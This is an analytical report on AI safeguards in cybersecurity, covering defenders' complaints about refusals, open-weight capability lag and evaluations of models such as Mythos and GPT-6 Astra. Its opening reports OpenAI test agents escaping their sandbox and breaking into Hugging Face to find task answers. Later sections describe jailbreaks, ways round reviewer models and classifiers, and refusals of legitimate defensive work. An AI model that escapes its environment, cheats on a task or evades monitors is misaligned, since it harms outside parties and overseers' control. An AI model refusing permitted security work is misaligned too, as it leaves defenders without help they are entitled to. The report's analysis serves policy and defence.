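OpenAI's technical report says the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, without its usual classifiers so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks, and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with safeguards on, took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluation group's staff members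 and a contractor from Redwood Research, confirms that OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack.

The breach involved none of the four criminal routes, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards it controlled. Hugging Face was right that no usage policy had bound its attacker, but a criminal couldn't have escaped the policy in the same way.

*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, uses the breach to argue that refusals on hosted models stop "little determined offense while reliably obstructing defense". WWT correctly points out that the attacker never used a commercial service with safeguards. But this means the breach can't show how well those safeguards work. WWT also accepts that the breach showed how capable an advanced model is without refusals, and says this is why refusals exist. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) similarly concluded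 that the best models, without additional safeguards, will find an exploit if there is one.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the attack. It checked three of them afterwards:

- The classifiers would have flagged the models' answers in the hacking test as unsafe.
- A second model, which reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.
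- With the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

The second and third results are reassuring about models that go wrong during ordinary work, but they have little relevance to crime. Someone who wants to break into a company has good reason to skip an optional review and replace instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds.

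Classifiers are more relevant, because a customer can't turn them off. In this case they would probably have interrupted the agents, which weren't trying to get past a classifier. A criminal would try to get past one, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing exploits was the assigned task in OpenAI's test, so classifiers that flag those answers would presumably also flag a security team writing exploits for its own software.

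### Complaints from researchers

Researchers had begun complaining about AI guardrails before the breach. TechCrunch published *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* in June, the month the model launched, and covered the subject again in July. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarises the July report, which found that the guardrails were hindering both network defenders and people who look for flaws by attacking software.

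InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article from the same month, gives the researchers' reasons in more detail. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be in code that an outsider can't reach, or may require a rare configuration. Researchers build a controlled attack to find out, and repeat it after the repair to check that the flaw is gone.

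Anley's point doesn't depend on how many researchers agree with him. If a model reports possible flaws but won't help test them, a security team gets a longer list and no better idea of what to fix first. The team may then hurry to fix something harmless before it fixes a serious flaw.

Others complained that even after the provider had verified them, its models remained inconsistent. According to InternetUA, the same request could get a full answer one day, a cautious, shortened answer another day and a refusal on a third. Researchers and attackers can try again, but a security team can't rely on a tool in an emergency if it doesn't know whether it will get a full answer.

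Some teams have moved to open-weight models after repeated refusals. Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, said providers' policies push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese models, particularly the GLM family, because they can run these without anyone's approval. This disadvantages American providers and any company whose rules forbid Chinese software, although defenders who switch have the same models as criminals who do.

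Refusals don't explain every such move. Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which buys and sells previously unknown software flaws. He said his colleagues use advanced hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, but search for flaws and write exploits on local systems to keep the material under the company's control. One unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, so Crowdfense would have reason to keep that work away from a hosted model even if the model never refused.

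### A product engineer and a company under attack

People outside the security profession also have to fix security flaws. In the November 2026 blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards*, senior product engineer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code for easy ways to make his own product safer. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but after he told it to go ahead, a safeguard stopped the work.

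His anger is easy to understand, but this refusal may have done him little harm. Claude had already found the flaw, and an experienced engineer could probably write one line himself. His complaint about public exploits is stronger. When one appears for software he uses, he needs to know whether someone could adapt it to attack his services. He says Claude refuses to help him find out and suggests an older model, which also resists. He could apply for vetted access, but he objects to waiting several business days and handing over an identity document. An engineer who needs this help only a few times a year may skip checking the exploit instead, though a specialist who does this work every week might tolerate the process.

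techtipsy also asserts that criminals simply use models without safeguards. The engineer can testify to his own refusals, but he is in no better position than anyone else to know what criminals use. Many of the attackers whose records researchers have recovered used Claude.

A break-in at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, looks closer to the situation that critics describe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that attackers got into an older system in October and affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's online platform, some of whom stored API keys there. Developers then found unauthorised charges on their AI accounts. Сизов's *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (2026) reports that some lost more than $1,000. It adds that OpenCode's response exposed a growing problem, since companies without vetted access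 struggle to defend themselves against large attacks that use AI. The attackers used stolen access, one of the four routes, against a company that lacked the less restricted models.

But attackers using the stolen keys still faced whatever restrictions applied to the accounts' owners. OpenCode thought the attackers wanted large numbers of answers for distillation, which doesn't require a model to help with hacking, though sceptics said this motive was unproven. Vetted access might have helped OpenCode investigate faster, but the most urgent repairs didn't depend on an AI model. According to Сизов, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed were exposed, while OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore access and refund customers.

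### How far to trust the witnesses

These accounts show that refusals obstruct real defensive work, and they help explain how, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. People annoyed by a refusal are more likely to speak publicly about it than people whose model analysed an attack without difficulty.

A few interviews with people hindered by refusals are not enough to estimate how common the problem is. Suppose 100,000 people use AI models for security work. A journalist who interviewed ten people with complaints would hear much the same thing whether refusals seriously hindered 2% of users (2,000 people) or 40% (40,000).

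Security teams could replace some of this guesswork with their own records. Cisco Talos recommends that they monitor how often models refuse them and use the results to plan for future refusals. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on Talos' complaints, mentions a case in which Claude refused to read another AI agent's code. A count of refusals would not distinguish this case from a refusal that someone got round in ten seconds. To estimate the burden on defenders, a team would also need to record how long each refusal delayed it, whether another model could do the job, and how many requests it made in total, since 50 refusals a month could be a large share of its requests or a negligible one.

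Most of these sources also have a commercial interest in the issue. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models. noze advises companies to choose a fallback model in advance, and its website offers help to those under attack. Cisco and WWT sell security products or services. Researchers at NCC Group, Crowdfense and RemoteThreat would benefit directly from fewer restrictions on their work. The product engineer doesn't appear to be selling an alternative, which makes his account useful even though it is the angriest.

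Hugging Face gains if defenders follow its advice to prepare an open-weight model, so that advice deserves more scrutiny than its report of refusals. Inventing the refusals would have been a foolish risk, since the providers could check their own records. The company also said the episode was no argument against safeguards, which counts in its favour because a company that only wanted to advertise open models could have left that out.

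### Refusals as clues to flaws

The security company CrowdStrike has suggested that safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can also alert defenders to problems they can act on. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October 2026, calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". For instance, if a model discusses most of a program but refuses when it reaches one part, that part may contain something an attacker could use.

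The usefulness of such a clue depends on how often the safeguard also reacts to harmless code. Suppose a team has 1,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A filter that blocks 60% of the flawed files and 10% of the others would flag six flawed files and 99 harmless ones. Only about 6% of the flagged files would contain a serious flaw, compared with 1% of all the files. The team could find six of the ten flawed files by checking 105 files instead of 1,000, a worthwhile saving if each check takes an hour.

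A wider safety margin makes refusals a less useful clue. If the filter blocked 30% of the harmless files, the team would have to check 303 files to find the same six flaws. A refusal also doesn't show what is wrong with a file, so the team still has the difficult job of finding the flaw, by hand or with another model.

Attackers can use the same clue, because anyone who submits the same code to the same model will see the same refusal, and almost anyone can submit widely used open-source code. Defenders have an advantage with private code, which outsiders can't submit unless they have stolen it. CrowdStrike's idea may therefore make up for a little of the help a company loses when a model refuses to check its own software, but it wouldn't help responders like Hugging Face's, who already knew that the code they were examining was malicious.

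### The providers' position

Hugging Face said it was passing its experience on to the providers concerned. Anthropic and OpenAI don't dispute that safeguards block some legitimate work, and both offer vetted access as their main remedy. They also face critics who think the safeguards are too weak. According to OODA Loop, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos in June at least partly because of a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

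That gives a provider a strong reason to prefer false refusals. Wrongly blocking a responder may lose the provider a customer or bring an angry blog post, but missing a jailbreak may force it to withdraw its best model. Anthropic had just gone through such a withdrawal when it installed the stricter classifier on Fable 5, and the responders at Hugging Face were among the first to encounter that classifier.

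Anthropic has also defended safeguards by comparing Claude with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the family Hugging Face used to rescue its investigation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. The paper concludes that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, though it accepts that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

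Anthropic sells the model that did better in this comparison. The tests also used simple techniques, so they don't show that Claude would resist a persistent expert. The difference is still large enough to matter to an unskilled attacker. It also matters to defenders. Hugging Face's responders needed a model that rarely refuses, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no refusals in the excerpts they examined from unaltered GLM models.

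Jeff Crume, a security engineer at IBM, accepts much of the critics' case but not their conclusion. He expects some developers to build in safeguards and others not to, and says it takes only one wrongdoer to get round them. He still thinks security teams should make safeguards a priority, and hopes AI will help defenders find unknown flaws before attackers do. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a model of similar ability. If so, temporarily keeping a model from attackers can help defenders far more than refusals hurt them, provided the right defenders have access and attackers can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

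## Capabilities attackers cannot easily get elsewhere

Keeping a model from attackers achieves little if they can do the same work with another. The asymmetry claim assumes they can. This is plausible for most of the jobs in the attackers' recovered logs, which involved known flaws and poorly protected systems. The strongest models can do much harder work, so the assumption needs to be tested separately for them.

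### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous to release. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

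The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

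The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. It had no security staff trying to stop the model, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, soon matched this result. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received, finished it in six of ten. That version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that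 recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

Attackers could therefore get some of Mythos Preview's ability from GPT-5.5 if they got past its safeguards, as the institute's experts did in six hours. The restriction on Mythos Preview denied such attackers only the abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An intruder who wants to use an unknown software flaw has to find it and then write an exploit for it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assesses these two skills separately. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

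Mythos Preview arrived seven months sooner than expected from the trend in what the best models could do at each date. That figure doesn't measure how long attackers had to wait for a comparable model, which depends on how quickly other developers catch up with Mythos Preview.

Epoch considered the evidence on finding flaws less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they were searching much harder as well as using a better model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

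Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a more demanding test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. A single program can't establish whether it is better in general, especially a program with so few flaws left to find.

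Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately how serious each flaw was, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit.

If so, withholding Mythos Preview hinders attackers more than it hinders ordinary defenders, because an attacker needs an exploit to use an unknown flaw, while a defender can often repair the flaw without writing one. Defenders still lose something. Chris Anley of NCC Group argued that they sometimes need to reproduce a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous.

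### AISLE's test of smaller models

AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws with AI, argued that much of Mythos Preview's ability was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight models identified the most prominent flaw, which had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years.

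Fort, AISLE's founder, took the one flawed function out of the operating system, explained where its data came from, and asked the models to assess it for security problems, so the models did not have to search for it. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found the flaw by itself. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that finding a flaw in a few lines is much easier than finding those lines in an enormous program.

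Fort replies that a well-designed search system would narrow the code down in the same way. That is reasonable, but the system would also have to examine thousands of harmless functions, and most of the models were bad at recognising harmless code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort tested six models on the flawed function and the repaired version, running each model three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 tests of the original, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 tests of the repaired code.

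Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that wrongly reported two-thirds of the others would produce about 6,700 false alarms. The rate for ordinary code should be lower, because a repaired function resembles a flawed one more than ordinary code does. But even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms.

One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes in either test. It was also the only one of eight to fully work out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Yet it misread a short, harmless piece of Java code that several weaker models read correctly. Fort takes this as evidence that no single model is best for security. It also means that an attacker who relied on small models would often not know which one to trust.

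AISLE's test provides even weaker evidence about exploitation. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's protections were missing, and they described plausible ways to attack it. None proposed the technique that Mythos Preview used, and AISLE didn't run any of their plans. Fort acknowledges the experiments don't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw without help.

AISLE's ordinary work is better evidence that finding flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview. Since mid-2025, the company's system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. In the discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort calls the small-model tests "toy experiments" and says AISLE found six flaws in curl after Mythos Preview found one. However, AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, within a system built by security experts. Criminals would have to build or obtain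 something similar. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

A separate test supports part of AISLE's argument. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder material, but that a good harness (the software that directs a model's work) closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Attackers with the right expertise can therefore probably get nearly as much help finding flaws from open-weight models as from widely sold hosted ones. None of these tests shows the same for exploiting them.

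### Evaluations of open-weight models

GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

GLM-5.2 was much worse at exploitation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared it with American models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table shows how much of ExploitBench each model completed and how many of the difficult hacking puzzles in CAISI's own collection it solved.

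| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI switched off the filters on the American models for these tests, so their scores show roughly what an attacker could gain from a complete bypass. GLM-5.2 scored 37% as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and 60% as high on the puzzles. In the earlier calculation, attackers whose model completed half as many tasks as the defenders' model lost five times as much time. The 50% assumed there lies between these two results.

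But the calculation assumed that defenders could use the better model, and most can't use Mythos Preview. An ordinary penetration tester can download GLM-5.2 but can't write exploits with Mythos Preview, and the same is true of a criminal. For the strongest capabilities, safeguards therefore give a small group of selected organisations an advantage over attackers, but leave other defenders no better off than attackers.

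GLM-5.2's own safeguards would do little to hinder either of them. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to develop an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks.

Open-weight models are also cheap. In the UK institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the model failed by chance, but not if every attempt failed at a step the model couldn't do.

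### Estimates of the capability lag

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it appears in one anyone can run without restrictions. Evaluators usually estimate it by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag with two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

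Other estimates are similar. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises a study that measured models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert and found GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index to assess the newer GLM-5.3.

Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a much shorter lag than CAISI (2026) found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

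| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
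| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |

Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity in 2026, but it covers only levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached. If they never matched a particular model, evaluators could not measure how far they lagged behind it. In July the institute warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

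Early testing suggested that Chinese models might take a while to match the top American models in cyberattack ability. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

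Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's simulated networks, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. The institute used three new networks with stronger protection than its older ones. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. The institute concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same.

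Organisations that received Mythos Preview in April may have had a longer advantage. Epoch considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so those organisations probably had about seven months before anyone could download a model of similar ability. However, the institute's result concerns attacks on networks, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write exploits as well as Mythos 5.

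Moonshot tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro might otherwise have been more capable, but it still reached Mythos 5's level on these networks. Moonshot's decision also weakens the argument that Chinese developers will release anything American companies hold back.

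### GPT-6 Astra and the hardest network

By the time Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, OpenAI's models had surpassed it. The UK AI Security Institute built a new simulated network, Zero Energy, to test whether models could break into a company that took security seriously. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists reviewed the network's security and that its builders deliberately left no way in. A model therefore had to find a route the builders didn't know about.

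GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a price that would deter almost nobody.

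Zero Energy had no security team watching for the attack, and a mistake in its setup gave the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't establish that Astra could do the same to a company whose staff responded to alarms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

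The security company Irregular found a similar improvement on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for tasks that require a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, and for CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy targets | 14% | 63% |
| Medium targets | 15% | 30% |
| Hard targets | 17% | 39% |
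| Elite targets | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, according to figures that Epoch collected. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is about as capable as Mythos 5, it is still well behind GPT-6 Astra. SecurityWeek reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench and discovered two previously unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing it on other benchmarks.

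OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", its rating for a model that can, among other things, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, at "High".

Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos 5, but OpenAI sells Astra to the public and relies on safeguards to stop customers from using its full hacking ability. An attacker who can get that ability through a jailbreak or stolen account doesn't have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. The institute switched off the safeguards for its test, so the result shows what such an attacker could gain, but not how hard it would be to get.

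### Restriction as a head start

Restricting a model can give some defenders time to prepare, but it can't keep the model's capabilities from attackers forever if other developers will reach the same level. The UK institute describes the capability lag as a period in which defenders can act before attackers have the same capability without safeguards.

The longer that period lasts, the fewer flaws remain. Suppose, for example, that a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in important software, and vetted defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After one month 900 are left, after two months 810, and after *m* months 1,000 × 0.9^*m*.

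| Lag | Flaws fixed | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 729 |
| 5 months | 41% | 590 |
| 7 months | 52% | 478 |
| 10 months | 65% | 349 |

If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they fix about 52% of all the flaws during a seven-month lag (1 − 0.9^7), but only about 27% during a three-month lag. To fix 52% in three months, they would have to fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each month.

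The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep introducing. If they added 30 a month, about 635 flaws would remain after seven months instead of 478. Defenders would have reduced the total by only 37%. They can lower the number of new flaws by using the restricted model to check code before releasing it.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a programmer writes a patch and users install it. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, but some of these may still be unpatched on millions of machines. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving models a flawed program along with the patch that fixes it. GLM-5.2 completed about a fifth of the test, while Astra completed all of it.

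A head start could also be more useful than the example suggests. Defenders only need to fix the flaws that attackers would find and exploit. If the model that attackers eventually get tends to find the same flaws as the defenders' model, defenders will have been fixing the right ones.

Only defenders with access to the restricted model get the full head start. Everyone else benefits if those defenders repair software that other people use. A small company benefits when a vetted team fixes the web browser its employees use, but nobody is using the restricted model to check the company's own badly configured server.

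### What shortens the lag

A developer can lose its lead when competitors independently build similar models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. A company that restricts its own model can't stop a competitor from selling a similar one with weaker safeguards.

Developers can also catch up by distillation. A joint congressional report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants the United States to penalise such extraction, so it has a reason to emphasise its role. Researchers at Graphistry separately suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but Axios presents this only as a claim.

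If distillation is important, restricting a model may both begin the lag before other developers catch up and lengthen it. Developers need many answers from a model to distil it, and they can't easily get them from one that only a few organisations may use. Safeguards can have a similar effect, as when Z.ai gave up its attempt to distil Fable's hacking skills.

Theft would shorten the lag more abruptly. Someone who stole a partner's access to Mythos 5 could use the model without waiting months for an open-weight equivalent. Anthropic could revoke that access once it noticed the theft, but it could not take back copied weights. The criminal group that tried to access an unreleased Claude model failed, but its attempt shows that restricting a model makes it a target.

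The theft of a restricted model would not necessarily help all attackers. A government that stole one would probably keep it secret, so most defenders would still have their head start against ordinary criminals. But they might not know that they had lost that head start against the government, which could use flaws they had not yet fixed.

Better software around a model can also shorten the lag. Iozzo's results suggest that a good harness gives an open-weight model much of the bug-finding ability of a better model. The institute didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A skilled group could therefore reach a given level of capability sooner than the published estimates imply.

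Defenders can waste part of the lag even if nobody shortens it. In the invented example, a team that spends two of its seven months applying for access fixes 41% of the flaws instead of 52%.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, interrupting defenders' access to these restricted models. The government imposed the controls at least partly because of a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

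Anthropic examined the reported bypass and found that the same technique worked on other models. This weakens the case for controlling only these two models but doesn't eliminate it, because a technique that works on several models is more dangerous on the most capable one, which gives the attacker better help.

Security leaders protested against the controls with a strong argument, which was that they excluded people by nationality, whatever those people wanted to do with the model. A foreign hospital's security team lost access to Fable 5 along with any foreign criminals, and the suspension then cut off Americans too. Attackers could still use other models. On 16 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

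The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If an 18-day interruption stopped all the defenders' work in the invented example, they would fix about 49% of the flaws in seven months instead of 52%. That loss is modest, but a three-month interruption would reduce the share to 34%.

The suspension also had some benefit, because attackers could not use Fable 5 while Anthropic developed the stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique. Anthropic could perhaps have installed the classifier without withdrawing the model, but the technique would have kept working until the classifier was ready.

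### Findings with no known outside source

Sometimes an AI company discovers something that attackers cannot get from any other known source. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their work had uncovered. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had told the US government about them.

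Attackers can't get these findings directly through any of the usual four routes. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't provide them, and a stolen account gives access to a model but not to the company's unpublished research. However, the same models might be able to repeat the discoveries, which may be why the companies are also adding safeguards to prevent the models from helping people develop new attacks on cryptography.

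The restriction burdens defenders because independent cryptographers can't examine weaknesses they might help repair. But publishing the findings would reveal the weaknesses to attackers immediately, while replacing a widely used cryptographic method can take years. Delaying publication briefly would therefore help little unless the people who maintain the affected systems learned of the weaknesses in the meantime.

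Evaluators can estimate how far open-weight models lag behind because anyone can test them. They cannot check this way whether another company or government has made the same cryptographic discovery, since whoever made it would have good reason to keep it secret.

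## Ways to relieve defenders, including open weights

A provider could end false refusals by switching off its safeguards, but attackers would then get the same help. A good remedy takes a large burden off defenders and gives attackers little they don't already have. The main proposals are better decisions about what to refuse, vetted access, open-weight models that defenders keep as a fallback, and the open release of strong models.

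### Judging a request by its content

Better refusal decisions would help defenders without requiring anything of them. Improvement is possible, since Claude Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer defensive conversations than Fable 5's and still caught nearly as many harmful requests.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to decide which requests to refuse. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. They think providers rely too much on banning whole topics and on what users say they intend. Their framework ignores stated intent and rates the technical content of a request on five properties.

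| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work the model would do | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | Likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | Expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert; expert with 10 or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
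| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Almost never; routinely |

Contribution (how much of the work the model does) and complexity (how difficult the work is) together indicate how much an answer would help an attacker. A model that does most of a difficult job gives a novice a new ability, while one that does an easy job only saves time. But complexity is also a reason to answer, because inexperienced defenders gain the most from expert help.

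In one example, a user gives the model a set of cloud credentials and tells it to find files whose names suggest passwords, download them and delete the day's activity logs. The experts rated the model's contribution as meaningful, the risk as medium and the complexity as fairly low. They thought the request had limited defensive benefit and that legitimate users would rarely make it. The paper's strictest sample policy allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse this one. Three leading models refused one version of the request but complied with another that differed only in its introduction.

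The framework can also separate requests that look alike. The experts rated a question about making a program start automatically on Windows as low-risk and quite common, but rated a nearly identical question about a Cisco network device as medium-risk and uncommon. A provider could therefore answer the first and refuse the second, although standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category.

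Yet the strictest sample policy would refuse both, because the experts rated the defensive benefit of each as negligible. That seems wrong for the Windows question, because defenders like the hospital technician need the answer to remove malware. Linder and colleagues also say the question has "meaningful defensive relevance", which is hard to reconcile with the negligible rating. The framework makes such judgements easier to inspect, but a provider that adopts a bad rating will still refuse people it should help.

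Linder and colleagues haven't measured how many false refusals their method would prevent. They had experts rate requests by hand, but a provider would need software to do it. The method also rates each request separately, so it can miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces.

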